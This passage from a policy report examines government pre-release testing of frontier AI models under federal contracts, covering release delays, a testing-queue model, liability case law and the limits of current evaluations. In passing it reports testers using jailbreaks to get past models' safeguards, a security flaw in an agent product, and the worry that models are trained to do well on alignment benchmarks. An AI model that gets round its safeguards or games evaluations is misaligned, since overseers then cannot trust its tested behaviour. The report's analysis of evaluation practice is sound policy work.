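The ratings also had advantages that AI findings would lack. The institute can buy a car from a dealer, so it doesn't need the manufacturer's cooperation. It also works alongside a federal regulator that, as ABC News notes, publishes its own crash data and sets national safety standards. Most importantly, a driver who chooses a highly rated car protects their own family. A company choosing a coding assistant would care a great deal about a flaw like the one in ChatGPT Agent, which could have let an attacker impersonate the company's staff, but it has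 less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger attack somebody else.

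## How much each design would delay commercial releases

A government test can delay a model's release in three ways. The developer may have to hold the model back while the testing window runs, wait for a tester to become free, or repair the model and resubmit it after a bad result. An access-only condition can cause the first two delays. The third arises only when the contract attaches a consequence to the result, because otherwise the developer can release the model and repair the fault later or not at all.

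### How access alone can postpone a launch

If a developer finishes a model on 1 March and its federal contract requires it to give CAISI 30 days of access "before any deployment", the public can't have the model until 31 March, even if CAISI finds nothing wrong or never tests it. If the model would have earned $100 million a week, about $430 million of sales arrive a month late, and some customers may go to a rival. "Deployment" could also include use by the developer's own staff, in which case the clause would slow work on the next model too.

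The delay is shorter if CAISI tests the model while the developer is still doing its own checks. If a developer spends three weeks on safety tests after training, a 21-day window that opens the day those tests begin would add no delay. The White House's August framework makes this overlap harder because officials asked for models close to their final form. People briefed on the framework also told Axios that employees would have limited access to a model during the 30-day review. If those employees include the developer's engineers, they may struggle to fix faults during the review.

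Executive Order 14409 could keep a model from the public for longer than its 30-day window, which covers only the time before release to trusted partners. The provisions that the law firm Ropes & Gray describes set no limit on the time between that release and the public one. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise customers waiting for new models to prepare for delays.

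### From 90 days to 30

The first draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing hours beforehand, telling reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it". According to CyberScoop, he worried that the order could hurt American companies competing with China.

The Washington Times (2026) reports concerns in the AI industry that a long window could delay products or stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. It names Elon Musk among those said to have opposed the draft. Some industry officials wanted the government to have only 14 days, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm.

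David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, negotiated the final terms. A source told Axios that Sacks secured the 30-day limit and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it compulsory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pushed for the sentence disclaiming any licensing requirement. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry in an order that was otherwise much the same.

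These accounts describe a negotiation, and none includes an estimate of how long the tests take, so an agency drafting a contract shouldn't treat 30 days as a technical finding. CAISI might need less time for a minor update and more for a model with unfamiliar abilities.

### How long testing has taken

The best public evidence of delay is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 24 June 2026 Altman told staff that the government wanted the company to release the model first to a short list of partners and would approve access customer by customer. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came out of talks with the White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser. CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The model reached the public on 9 July, 15 days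 after Altman's message.

Those 15 days included repairs to the model as well as testing. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). It is also unclear when OpenAI would otherwise have launched. The company objected that the arrangement kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* quotes OpenAI saying the process should not become "the long-term default".

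Other testing times are mostly secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the August framework and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then withheld key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### CAISI's budget and staff

Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to $15 million because they count different things. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of Congress, puts the centre's share of NIST's $1.85 billion appropriation at $10 million. Sexton cites $15 million, which matches a total from Transformer that includes half of a two-year loan. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the official baseline as $11.0 million.

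The administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget to $28.0 million in fiscal year 2027 while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, according to Gates and Szakal's June presentation. Sexton wants Congress to authorise at least $100 million a year.

None of these sources gives a head count for CAISI, but a NIST recruitment page describes its teams as small. The centre can hire only US citizens who will work in person at its offices in Washington or San Francisco. It has also lost two directors, one after only days and the next after a few months, leaving the head of NIST to run the centre as well, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026.

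### Why a queue forms before testers run out of time

A small centre can create long waits even if it has enough staff to test every model over a year. Suppose developers submit 30 models a year and CAISI can test 34. It works on one model at a time, and each test takes the same 1.53 weeks (52 weeks divided by 34). The average wait before a test starts is then:

> wait = utilisation × test time / (2 × (1 − utilisation))

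Utilisation is the share of the year that the testers are busy, which here is 30/34, or 88.2%. The wait is therefore 0.882 × 1.53 / (2 × 0.118), or about 5.7 weeks. Including the test itself, a model spends about seven weeks at CAISI.

The wait is long because models arrive at random. CAISI may have nothing to do for two weeks in April and then receive four models in the first week of May. It can't use the idle weeks to test models that haven't arrived, and it has so little spare capacity that clearing the backlog takes a long time.

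Small changes in the workload or capacity can make a large difference:

| Tests requested a year | Tests CAISI can run a year | Average wait before testing starts | Models fully tested within 21 days of submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 | 5.7 weeks | 27% |
| 30 | 40 | 2 weeks | 59% |
| 30 | 68 | 2 days | 99% |
| 33 | 34 | 25 weeks | 7% |

Six more tests a year would cut the average wait by about two-thirds, and doubling capacity would almost eliminate it. In the last row, three failed models a year come back for a second test, which raises the long-run average wait to 25 weeks, although the wait would take years to reach that level.

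The figures of 30 and 34 are invented, since nobody outside CAISI knows its real capacity. NIST has published a count of completed evaluations, but not how long each took or how many ran at once. The formula also assumes that CAISI takes models in order, none drops out, and developers submit models independently of one another. In practice, developers watch their rivals. Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6, and such bunching would lengthen the waits. CAISI could shorten them by booking slots in advance or giving minor updates a quicker test.

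The Federation of American Scientists suggests that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory could also provide capacity, since they already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Under its proposal for Executive Order 14409, the centres would serve as outside assessors, while federal agencies kept the final decision. The federation admits that adding a step between the developer and those agencies would take time, but calls the delay manageable. That seems reasonable if the centres take over some of the testing, but they will lengthen the process if they only check tests that the government has already run.

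### Repair and a second test

Repairs can take from a day to several weeks. OpenAI fixed the security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay to a new model while it developed stronger safeguards. Amodei wrote that the company's misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company also limited its employees' use of the model and might extend the delay in January.

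No government test or contract required Anthropic to wait. The episode shows that a developer will sometimes accept a long delay for safety, and that improving a filter isn't always quick or cheap.

Under a pass-fail condition, a developer whose model fails must also wait for another test. If CAISI received 30 models a year and could test 34, a failed model that needed six weeks of repairs would be out of use for about 13 more weeks, seven of them back at CAISI. Even a one-day repair would keep a model out of use for more than seven weeks. CAISI could move repaired models to the front of the queue, but all other developers would then wait longer.

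How much of this delay reaches the public depends on what the contract makes the developer postpone. The table below uses the same example, starts counting when the model is ready and leaves out the extra congestion caused by retests:

| Contract term | Delay to public release | Delay to agencies' use |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days' access before delivery to an agency | None | Up to 3 weeks |
| 21 days' access before public release | Up to 3 weeks | Up to 3 weeks |
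| A completed test before public release, whatever the result | About 7 weeks | About 7 weeks |
| A pass before agencies' use | None | About 7 weeks, or 20 after a failure and a six-week repair |
| A pass before public release | About 7 weeks, or 20 after a failure and a six-week repair | The same |

An access-only condition that requires a *completed* test can therefore delay the public more than a pass-fail condition that covers only agencies' use.

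### Ways to limit the delay

A deadline is the simplest remedy. OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer release its model once CAISI's time ran out, and the model clause for access-only contracts does the same after 21 days. The developer knows the longest it will have to wait, but some models will launch untested. In the first queue example, only 27% of models would have completed testing by the deadline, and 57% would not have started. A pass-fail contract would also have to say whether an unfinished test counted as a pass. If it did, even the most dangerous model of the year might pass because it was submitted when the queue was long.

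Sexton also suggests a time limit on the decision, so that any block on a model is temporary and reversible. That would stop officials from blocking a repaired model indefinitely. But if the block expired automatically, a developer could wait it out without repairing the model.

CAISI could also test models during development. Anthropic has already brought in outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, with what Johnson describes as "employee-like access" to its models. Government testers with similar access could find a weakness months before launch, while the developer still had time to retrain the model. However, the model may change after they test it, and early access gives more people a chance to leak or steal an unfinished product. Testing several versions of each model would also take more of CAISI's time. A sensible compromise would be to run the slow tests early and spend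 a few days checking the final version, though CAISI would need to start again if the developer had made major changes.

Provisional clearance would let some customers use a model before testing ends. An agency might let its security team run the model on an isolated network for 60 days, then extend access to other staff if the full test went well. The agency gets some benefit from the model immediately, but accepts the risk that the first checks missed a fault. It may also have to take the model away from people who depend on it.

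If provisional clearance covers commercial customers, someone has to choose which ones get access. GPT-5.6's limited preview worked this way, and OpenAI's complaint was largely about the customers left out. Ropes & Gray warns that choosing trusted partners under the executive order could create a tiered market in which some companies get the best models first. For example, a bank with early access could find holes in its own software weeks before a smaller competitor.

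Limiting the bar to government use avoids these problems for commercial customers, who can buy the model on launch day. It may not delay agencies much either, because they often get new models later than the public. GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported the arrival of a version authorised for government work on 4 August, 26 days later. CAISI could have started a 21-day test at the public launch and finished before agencies could use the model.

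With this remedy, everyone outside government loses the early warning. If CAISI discovers on 20 July that a model released on 9 July can break into hospital networks, an agency can refuse to use it, but criminals may have had it for 11 days. An agency could ease this trade-off by asking for access before public release but barring only its own use if the model fails. The developer would then have to delay the public launch until the access window ended, but would not need a pass to go ahead.

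### Competition with China

Trump objected that the 90-day draft could cause American companies to lose their lead over China. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the White House had dropped the original signing plans over concerns that the order would interfere with innovation.

A federal contract would not delay most Chinese developers' releases, and a customer who can't wait for an American model might download a Chinese one instead. The August framework would not prevent this, since it explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release.

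A fixed three-week testing window delays each new version by three weeks, but the delays don't add up across versions as long as developers keep working during testing. CAISI found in its July assessment that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, and a gap of that kind is unlikely to close in three weeks. A 90-day window, or a queue that grew every month, would be a much more serious concern. Testing could also slow the development of later versions if it kept the developer's own researchers from using the model.

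Sexton replies that the government already delays models unpredictably, as it did with Fable 5. A developer can plan a launch around a known testing window but not around a letter from the Commerce Department. Sexton argues that such arbitrary interventions slow innovation and undermine public trust.

That is a good argument for a predictable process, but a contract clause can't guarantee one. The Commerce Department could still restrict a model that had completed its 21 days at CAISI, and the developer would then face both delays. The clause would save time overall only if officials trusted CAISI's tests enough to intervene less often. The China objection is weakest against a bar that applies only to agencies' use, because American companies could still release their models to everyone else as soon as they were ready.

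## Whether testing implies government approval, and who is liable

When a testing window ends, the developer can tell its customers that the government has examined the model. Some will conclude that the government judged it safe, even if CAISI found serious faults and had no power to act on them. This implied approval matters most when something goes wrong. If criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers and patients are harmed, the patients might sue the government for missing or ignoring the danger. If they sue the developer instead, it might cite the test in its defence. Congress and the public may blame CAISI whatever the courts decide.

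No known court ruling addresses a government test of an AI model, so the best guides are older cases about aircraft, vaccines and houses.

### When victims can sue the government

The federal government is immune from lawsuits unless it consents to them. Congress gave broad consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people claim compensation when a federal employee's negligence harms them. The government is liable only where a private person would be, under the law of the state where the negligence happened. The patients would therefore have to show that CAISI broke a duty under state law. They would probably rely on the "Good Samaritan" rule, under which anyone who takes on the job of protecting others, even for free, must do it with reasonable care. It is far from obvious that a national security test creates such a duty to a hospital's patients.

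Even if it does, the Act has exceptions that could defeat the claim. The discretionary function exception protects decisions that involve a real choice and rest on public policy, such as how to spend a small inspection budget, even if the official chose badly.

In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this exception to aircraft certification. In 1973 a lavatory fire filled a Boeing 707 with smoke on a flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and 124 of the 135 people on board died. The airline and the families argued that federal officials should not have certified the design, because the lavatory's waste bin broke fire safety rules. Other plaintiffs sued over a small plane that crashed near Las Vegas after a fire linked to its cabin heater. There was no sign that a federal inspector had looked at the waste bin or the heater.

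The Federal Aviation Administration had fewer than 400 engineers, while a manufacturer might submit about 300,000 drawings and changes for one large airliner. The agency therefore left most of the checking to manufacturers and spot-checked their work. The Court held that this was a policy choice about how to use limited resources, and that the exception also covered inspectors' decisions about what to check. It said the agency's duty was to promote air safety, "not to insure it". The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later applied the same reasoning in *Holbrook v. United States* to an inspector's certification of an individual aircraft.

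CAISI's work under an access-only condition looks much like this. Its staff choose which risks to test for, how long to spend and whom to warn. A patient who sued because CAISI had skipped a test, or had found a danger and told too few people, would probably lose.

### How a fixed pass mark changes the government's position

A mandatory rule can remove that protection. In 1979, two-month-old Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from a dose of Orimune, an oral polio vaccine, and was left almost completely paralysed. His family sued the federal government because it had licensed the vaccine and approved the release of the batch that contained his dose. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue.

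By law, officials could license a vaccine only after receiving the manufacturer's test data and determining that the product met safety standards. If they skipped either step, or licensed a vaccine they had found to fail, the exception did not apply because they had no discretion. The rules did let officials choose how to police individual batches, but the family claimed that the agency had adopted its own policy of testing every batch and blocking any that failed. The Court held that if this was true, the exception did not cover an official who knowingly released a failing batch either. An agency can therefore expose itself to lawsuits by adopting a strict policy, even if Congress did not require one.

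The Court did not decide whether the government can be held liable when officials follow every required step but reach the wrong answer. The family said officials were applying objective scientific standards, while the government said they were making policy judgements. In one of the disputed tests, monkeys were injected with the vaccine and their nerve damage was compared with that from a reference vaccine, so even a written standard left room for interpretation. In related litigation, an appeals court in 1993 upheld a ruling against the government for approving Orimune that did not meet this standard.

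A pass mark for AI models could raise the same dispute. If agency policy is to fail any model that gives working attack code in more than five of 100 replies, a tester who counts 30 such replies and records a pass has made no policy judgement. The LSU Law Center's *Ministerial Tasks* uses a health department checklist as an example, treating the work of following it as outside the exception. The government would have a better argument if testers had to decide whether a model gave "significant" help to someone making a biological weapon, and the policy required them to weigh that danger against the model's benefits.

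Applied to a testing condition, the cases suggest these results:

| What officials did | Would the discretionary function exception protect the government? |
|---|---|
| Chose to test for hacking and missed a biological danger | Probably |
| Found a danger under an access-only condition and did not warn the public | Probably, unless a policy required a warning |
| Used a model without the test that agency policy required | Probably not |
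| Used a model they knew had failed, although agency policy barred it | Probably not |
| Completed the required test but wrongly recorded a pass | Depends on whether the test called for policy judgement |

Courts still enforce this distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *North Dakota v. United States* (2024) describes the state's lawsuit over the Army Corps of Engineers' management of federal land during protests against the Dakota Access Pipeline. In 2025 the trial judge awarded North Dakota nearly $28 million, after finding that the Corps had not followed its own mandatory permit procedures.

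The source of the pass mark also matters, because *Berkovitz* refers to a "federal statute, regulation, or policy" that tells an employee what to do. A clause in one contract may not count as one, but a class deviation that barred staff across an agency from using models that failed probably would.

Liability also depends on what a pass allows. The polio vaccine reached the public because officials approved the batch. Requiring government approval for a model's public release, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, would put the government in a similar position towards anyone the model harmed. If failing the test only stops agencies from using a model, the hospital's patients would struggle to show that a mistaken pass had hurt them, since the criminals could have bought the model even if it had failed. A patient harmed at a veterans' hospital that used a model after it had failed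 would have a much better case.

### Claims about a misleading result

The Act also bars claims that arise from misrepresentation, including careless misstatements. In 1957 Stanley Neustadt and his wife paid $24,000 for a house in Alexandria, Virginia, which the Federal Housing Administration had appraised at $22,750. Within a month of moving in, they found large cracks in the walls and ceilings, because the house stood on clay that shifted when wet. A trial judge decided that a careful appraiser would have warned them, and awarded $8,000. The Supreme Court reversed the award in *United States v. Neustadt* (1961) because the couple had lost money by relying on an inaccurate government statement. The Act barred their claim even though they blamed the careless inspection behind that statement.

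Onilea Neal had more success after borrowing $21,170 from the Farmers Home Administration to build a prefabricated house in Tennessee. An official inspected it three times and reported nothing wrong, but the heating did not work properly and officials later found 13 other defects. Neal sued over the agency's poor supervision of the builder, not over its reports. In *Block v. Neal* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the misrepresentation exception did not bar this claim, because proper supervision might have made the builder fix the faults before she moved in. The Court did not decide whether she should win or whether the discretionary function exception applied.

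A bank that bought a model because CAISI had passed it, and then lost money when the model malfunctioned, would be in much the same position as the Neustadts and would probably get nothing from the government. The misrepresentation exception would be far less useful against the patient at the veterans' hospital, who may never have heard of CAISI and whose complaint would be that the hospital ran a model it was forbidden to run. The exception therefore bars many claims based on implied approval, but not the kind that *Berkovitz* allows.

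An agency could keep more of its immunity by letting a senior official waive the pass mark after weighing the danger against the agency's needs, because the waiver would be a policy judgement. But this would restore the discretion that supporters of a pass mark want to remove, and fear of lawsuits is a weak reason to do that. Under a clear rule, the government's greatest legal risk is that its own staff break the rule, and they can avoid most of that risk by following it.

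### Whether a test would protect the developer

A company that builds what the government orders can sometimes share the government's immunity. The leading case, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), concerned a Marine who drowned because he could not get out of a crashed helicopter, whose escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

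- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

A CAISI test would rarely satisfy the first condition, because CAISI examines a model that the developer has designed for its own customers. A pass mark of five bad replies in 100 sets a result but leaves the design to the developer. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected one contractor's defence because the specifications for its work were not reasonably precise. After Hurricane Katrina, flood victims in New Orleans had sued the contractor, Washington Group International, which did engineering work for the Army Corps of Engineers.

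The defence would fit better if the Pentagon ordered a hacking model with certain safeguards removed, and somebody later sued because those safeguards were missing. Testing access could then help the developer meet the third condition, since CAISI would have a record of the dangers the developer had disclosed.

A federal contract does not protect a company that ignores the government's instructions. In 2016 an employee of the military contractor Fluor carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan, wounding a soldier named Winston Tyler Hencely. Hencely sued Fluor, arguing that it had failed to supervise the bomber as the army required. The Supreme Court let the claim continue because the government had "neither ordered nor authorized" what Fluor did. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026),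 six of the nine justices refused to extend *Boyle* to conduct that went against the government's instructions.

Lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed. In Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*, one says that contractors will need to show a close link between their conduct and a specific federal policy, while another thinks the decision "does not change anything". Either way, a developer that supplied an agency with a materially different model from the one CAISI had tested could hardly claim to have followed the government's instructions. It might also have to wait to appeal. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* reports that a company cannot appeal at once if it loses before trial on a related defence, which covers contractors that do what the government has authorised.

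Congress created stronger protection in the SAFETY Act of 2002 for products and services that help prevent terrorism or limit its harm. Sellers apply to the Department of Homeland Security. If the department "designates" a product, the Act caps the seller's liability for a terrorist attack at a set amount of insurance and rules out punitive damages. If the department also "certifies" the product, courts must presume that the government contractor defence applies. A victim can overcome that presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's application.

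CAISI cannot grant this protection, though a good test result might support an application for a model that finds security holes in power grids. The protection applies only if the Homeland Security Secretary finds that the attack was an act of terrorism, which a ransom attack on a hospital may not be. It would also fit poorly with a claim that terrorists had used the model themselves, since the Act protects tools that defend against terrorists. Little case law addresses such questions. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, MGM Resorts sued survivors, citing its security contractor's certification. It then agreed to settle for up to $800 million before any court had ruled on the point.

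### Whether federal approval blocks state claims

Federal approval of a product sometimes prevents victims from suing its manufacturer under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to open Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the device premarket approval, which took an average of about 1,200 hours of review per application. A 1976 law barred states from adding their own safety requirements to the federal ones for medical devices, and the Supreme Court held that the law blocked the Riegels' claims.

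A year later, by contrast, the Supreme Court in *Wyeth v. Levine* upheld a Vermont court's $6.7 million award to Diana Levine, who had lost an arm after an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's warning label, but Congress had passed no similar bar on lawsuits over prescription drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

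A CAISI test is much closer to *Wyeth*. No statute gives the test any effect on state claims, and a contract between an agency and a company cannot take away the rights of a patient who never signed it. The developer can also strengthen its safeguards without asking CAISI. Even some compulsory federal reviews do not block state claims. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit over a pacemaker part that had gone through a quicker FDA review, which averaged about 20 hours and mainly checked whether a device was similar to one already on sale.

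Congress could give CAISI's tests more force. OpenAI's blueprint would override state laws that regulate the same frontier risks, but says that liability rules should not include "blanket safe harbors". In her critique, Khan notes that this leaves open whether complying with the federal rules would make a developer immune or would only be evidence of due care.

Without a new law, the most a developer could expect from testing is evidence for its defense. It could tell a jury that it had given CAISI access, fixed what the testers found and asked them to check again. But if CAISI had warned about the flaw and the developer had launched anyway, the same records would help the victim prove that the company knew. Ramakrishnan argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that the threat of liability can discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A compulsory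 test removes some of their choice about what to investigate, but it may also make their engineers more careful about what they email to CAISI.

### What customers read into a test

Tillipman calls the NSA's "covered frontier model" designation a risk label, but argues that taking part in the government's process still gives the developer a credential. A buyer can also cite that credential if the model later causes trouble. Another part of Executive Order 14409 makes the label look even more like a recommendation, because it directs CISA to help agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators get access to security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A water company that received such a model through a federal programme might reasonably think the government had vouched for it.

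Developers already mention government testing when they launch models. When Anthropic announced an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it said that the American and British institutes had jointly tested the model before release, but gave none of their results. The institutes published their findings four weeks later. The American testers had used publicly known jailbreaks to get past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The announcement was accurate, but a customer who read it in October would have known only that government experts had examined the model. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 was more useful because it included UK AISI's scores.

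A pass would be a stronger credential, since it suggests that somebody compared the model with a standard. Customers may not ask which standard, and a model that had passed a hacking test for one agency's network might still help someone make a biological weapon. People easily rely on official certificates. According to the Supreme Court, John Dowdle bought the small plane in *Varig* partly because the government had certified the installation of its cabin heater. The inspectors had apparently never looked at the heater.

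With an access-only condition, customers can see that CAISI had access to the model and that the developer then released it. They may assume that officials would have stopped a dangerous model, especially after Kevin Hassett compared testing to FDA drug approval. CAISI stopped publishing assessments of American frontier models in June 2026, so customers have since had little chance to learn what the testers concluded. Keeping the results secret strengthens the impression of government approval, because the developer can still advertise that the model was tested.

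### Blame after an attack

Officials who test a model also create a record of what they knew. If no one in government had examined the model that shut down the hospital, officials could tell Congress they had been unaware of the danger, but if CAISI had found the weakness three weeks before launch, they would have to explain what they did with the warning. Replying that the contract did not let them delay the launch would be awkward, because the government wrote the contract. Senator Warren asked this sort of question in her letter about Grok.

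If a model causes harm, a pass-fail condition makes officials' decision easier to defend if they refused the model, but harder if they passed it. Having passed it, they would have to defend both the test and the pass mark, perhaps to the families of people who had died. Rejecting a useful model would provoke less public anger, because few people would notice what they had missed. Officials could therefore become stricter than the evidence justifies.

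Officials' best protection under an access-only condition would be to show that they had used the warning. For example, the government could require CAISI to pass any serious finding to CISA within 48 hours. That would help defenders and leave a record that CAISI had done its job. But the requirement would also be a mandatory policy like the one in *Berkovitz*, so if CAISI's staff ignored it, the discretionary function exception might no longer protect the government.

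### Disclaimers and narrower claims

CAISI's predecessor warned that its joint findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet were preliminary and that the testers had had limited time and resources. NIST routinely states in its publications that naming a commercial product does not imply endorsement. Its regulations for calibration and testing services go further by prohibiting customers from using a result to suggest that NIST approves a product or that the result applies to similar items. NIST wrote that rule with laboratory instruments in mind, but it would suit AI models well because developers update them often. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI's unpublished agreements with developers restrict advertising in the same way.

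Disclaimers don't always work. The Neustadts' appraisal form stated that the appraised value did not establish the sale price, but the trial judge still found that they had relied on the appraisal in good faith. The disclaimer also did not address the couple's main problem, which was the clay under the house. Labels on American dietary supplements warn that the FDA has not evaluated their health claims, but a 2015 research review by Kesselheim, Connolly and colleagues concluded that these warnings do not reliably convey that message.

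A disclaimer may give the government little protection in court either. Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no enforceable rights, which would make it hard for a developer to sue to get a test or its results. But the duties that matter under the Tort Claims Act come from state law. In Neal's case, the regulations said the housing agency would take on no liability under the building contract, but the Supreme Court still let her negligence claim continue.

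The phrase "Tested by CAISI" leaves customers to guess what CAISI tested and what it found. They would learn much more from a statement that, for example, CAISI had tested a particular version for hacking from 3 to 24 February, had obtained attack code in 30 of 100 attempts, and had not tested for biological weapons. The statement should also make clear whether CAISI had finished its tests and whether the developer had changed the model since.

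A contract could require this. GSA has long used a clause that stops contractors from advertising in ways that suggest a government endorsement. A version for AI testing might read:

> Neither the Contractor nor the model's developer shall state or imply that the Government approves or endorses a model because CAISI has tested it. Any public statement by either that CAISI has tested a model shall name the version, the dates and the risks tested, and shall link to a published summary of the findings and the test's limits.

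An integrator would have to put the same term in its contract with the developer. If officials refused to let anyone publish a summary, the developer could not advertise the test, so it would have a commercial reason to press for publication. But the clause would not apply to the government's own announcements, and NIST has already publicised its testing agreements with all five developers.

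## Whether current tests can support a pass mark

A developer that loses a federal contract over a test result will want to know exactly what it failed. To write a pass-fail condition, an agency must name the harm it wants to prevent, choose a measurement that gives similar results when repeated, and set the score at which a model fails. It must also say when a model that has changed since the test must be retested.

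Repeating a measurement is hard because an AI model can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose again that a model fails if it gives working attack code in more than five of 100 replies. A model that does so 5% of the time in the long run, the highest rate the agency would accept, would fail this test 38% of the time. A worse model, with a long-run rate of 8%, would pass 18% of the time. Both figures come from the binomial distribution, which treats each reply as independent. With 1,000 replies and a limit of 50, the worse model would almost never pass.

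Long exercises are more expensive to repeat than short questions. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures what a model can do without its safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes testing this way as standard practice for hacking evaluations. A safeguard test measures what users can get from the product on sale, either by asking or by tricking the model.

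A model that fails a capability test could help an attacker who stole it or got past its safeguards, but the result does not show that any customer can get that help today. If a model fails a safeguard test, the testers got that help despite the safeguards, though a weak safeguard is usually easier to fix than a dangerous ability is to remove.

A pass is harder to interpret. A low capability score may mean that the model is weak or the testers did not know how to get the most from it. Testers who fail to break a safeguard have shown only that they could not do it in the time they had.

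UK AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, so a contract that demanded unbreakable safeguards would have rejected them all. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. An agency could therefore require safeguards to withstand ten hours of expert attack. GPT-5.5 would have failed that test, because UK AISI broke its safeguards in six hours, although results would depend on which experts the agency hired.

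An agency can consider the capability test first, then the safeguard test. If a model can't write useful attack code even without safeguards, their strength hardly matters for that risk. If it can, the agency should base its decision on the safeguard test, run on the version of the model its staff will use. The capability score is a better guide to the danger an open-weight model poses to the public, because anyone who downloads the model can try to remove its safeguards.

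### Which risks testers can measure

Testers are better equipped to measure hacking than other capabilities. They can give a model a simulated network to attack and count the steps it completes, and another team can repeat the test. The government also has a threshold for cyber capability, but it is classified.

In chemistry, CAISI and Scale have produced a repeatable test but no threshold. Their DualChem benchmark has 600 questions about chemistry that has both beneficial and harmful uses. According to FedScoop, Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models answered most questions even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. But a model that scores 67% could be useful in a laboratory, dangerous, or both. Before using the score as a pass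 mark, officials would have to work out how far it reflects real help to a novice trying to make a weapon.

Khan, in her critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, finds no accepted measure for two of the risks in OpenAI's blueprint: loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. She adds that testers lack agreed methods even for hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They can measure something in those fields, but they have not settled on what to measure or how.

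Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the model to do well on these benchmarks, which is part of the difficulty in assessing loss of control. Cotra thinks companies' claims about this risk are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that researchers should first concentrate on producing better evidence.

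Tests of automated AI research have a different problem, because models have become too good for them. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company's argument that the risk was very low relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this argument. In November, METR researchers reported that these abilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

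Even when a threshold is written down, it can be unclear whether a model has crossed it. METR examined extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That is useful advice for a company managing its own risks, but a contracting officer has to record a pass or a fail.

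### What a CAISI evaluation looks like

In spring 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. The scores that NIST published include these:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
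|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 32% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software tasks) | 81% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (CAISI's own software tasks) | 78% | 41% | 60% | 44% |

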